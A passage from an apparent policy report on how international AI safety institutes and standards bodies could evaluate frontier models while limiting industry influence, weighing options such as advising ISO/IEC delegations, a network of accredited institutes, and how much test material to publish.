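|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from ten allied countries and the EU write shared standards | High | Low | High |
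| The United States and China negotiate, perhaps with other countries | Medium | Medium | High |
| Institutes advise their countries' delegations at traditional standards organisations | Low | High | Low |

In the third arrangement, the institutes would directly limit industry's influence. The main traditional organisations, ISO and IEC, have a joint AI committee made up of national delegations. Most delegates lack deep knowledge of AI and consult people in their own countries, who often work for companies. If a safety institute became a delegation's main adviser, it could tell the delegates when a company's claim was wrong.

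This looks like a good idea for Britain, where the AI Security Institute can draw on its own tests. Many other countries have no comparable institute, and according to the proposal, most institutes would need bigger mandates and more staff. The ratings also date from 2024, before CAISI stopped publishing its assessments.

Roberts and Ziosi advise leaving frontier testing methods to institutes and business consortia, which would also give the institutes a larger role. They advise this partly because ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop.

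The interviewees said companies had considerable influence in the traditional organisations. Some big technology companies place experts on several national committees. Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, so a company that persuades five committees can affect five votes. However, OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent and preferred newer, faster organisations.

Handing frontier questions to those organisations would therefore move the work to groups in which developers are already active. They work more closely with advanced AI companies, according to the study itself, and include MLCommons, a benchmark consortium with many technology companies as members, and the developers' own Frontier Model Forum. Government institutes are more independent because they are publicly funded, but they too need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

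Relying on specialised partners would be safer if they supplied test methods and a public body decided what counted as a pass. The public body should also check methods that partners submit nearly finished. ISO and IEC have a procedure that lets outside organisations submit their own specifications for approval, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that such fast procedures involve less rigorous scrutiny, which creates a risk of corporate capture.

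#### A network instead of a central body

Komaitis would rather connect national AI institutes than put a single global institution in charge. His model is the internet, where separate organisations write technical standards and coordinate addresses and names, and none of them runs the whole network. The institutes would agree on common ways to test models, report incidents and handle data, so a test in London would be comparable with one in Nairobi. An institute that showed it could keep a frontier model secure would earn accreditation and then get controlled access to the model.

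A network would be harder to influence in some ways. A developer would have to persuade many institutes instead of one secretariat, and if one government silenced its institute, the others could keep publishing. But developers can withhold a model from an institute, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The internet's organisations didn't need a few companies' permission to examine the technology.

Institutes that compete for access have a reason to please the companies that grant it. Roberts and Ziosi add that when many organisations issue overlapping rules, companies can choose the ones they prefer. And if every institute had to accept the others' results, one institute's mistake could spread to the rest, as the FAA's mistaken approval of the 737 MAX spread to other regulators.

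A small central office could solve some of these problems. It could accredit the institutes and choose which two test each new model, so the developer couldn't pick its own testers. Governments would have to require developers to accept the office's choice.

### How much would these limits cost?

The strictest way to limit industry's influence is to exclude companies entirely. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty comes close. Under its guidelines, governments should deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary. Health officials lose little by following this advice, because researchers can measure the harm from smoking without the companies' help.

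An AI body would lose much more by excluding developers. In the earlier model of biased advice, a body that decided without advice had about twice the expected error of one that let the developer decide. The body could reduce that loss by running its own tests, but it shouldn't exclude developers from technical discussions until it can.

Full publication also has risks. If the body published all its test questions, developers could train models to pass the tests. A detailed report on how a model got around its safeguards could help criminals do the same, and publishing results on biological weapons could be more dangerous still. Access to a powerful model is a security risk in itself. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect any model it received, its spokesperson gave no specifics.

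Hungary has suggested a team of evaluators with security clearance, which would let more people see sensitive results without publishing them. But governments grant clearances, so a developer's home government might be able to keep critical foreign experts out.

The body could publish its general methods, its conclusions and every request to change a draft, while keeping test questions and dangerous details secret. Once developers had fixed a problem, it could release more about it. The body's staff should decide what to withhold and publish the reason each time, because a developer could otherwise call an embarrassing result a security risk to keep it secret.
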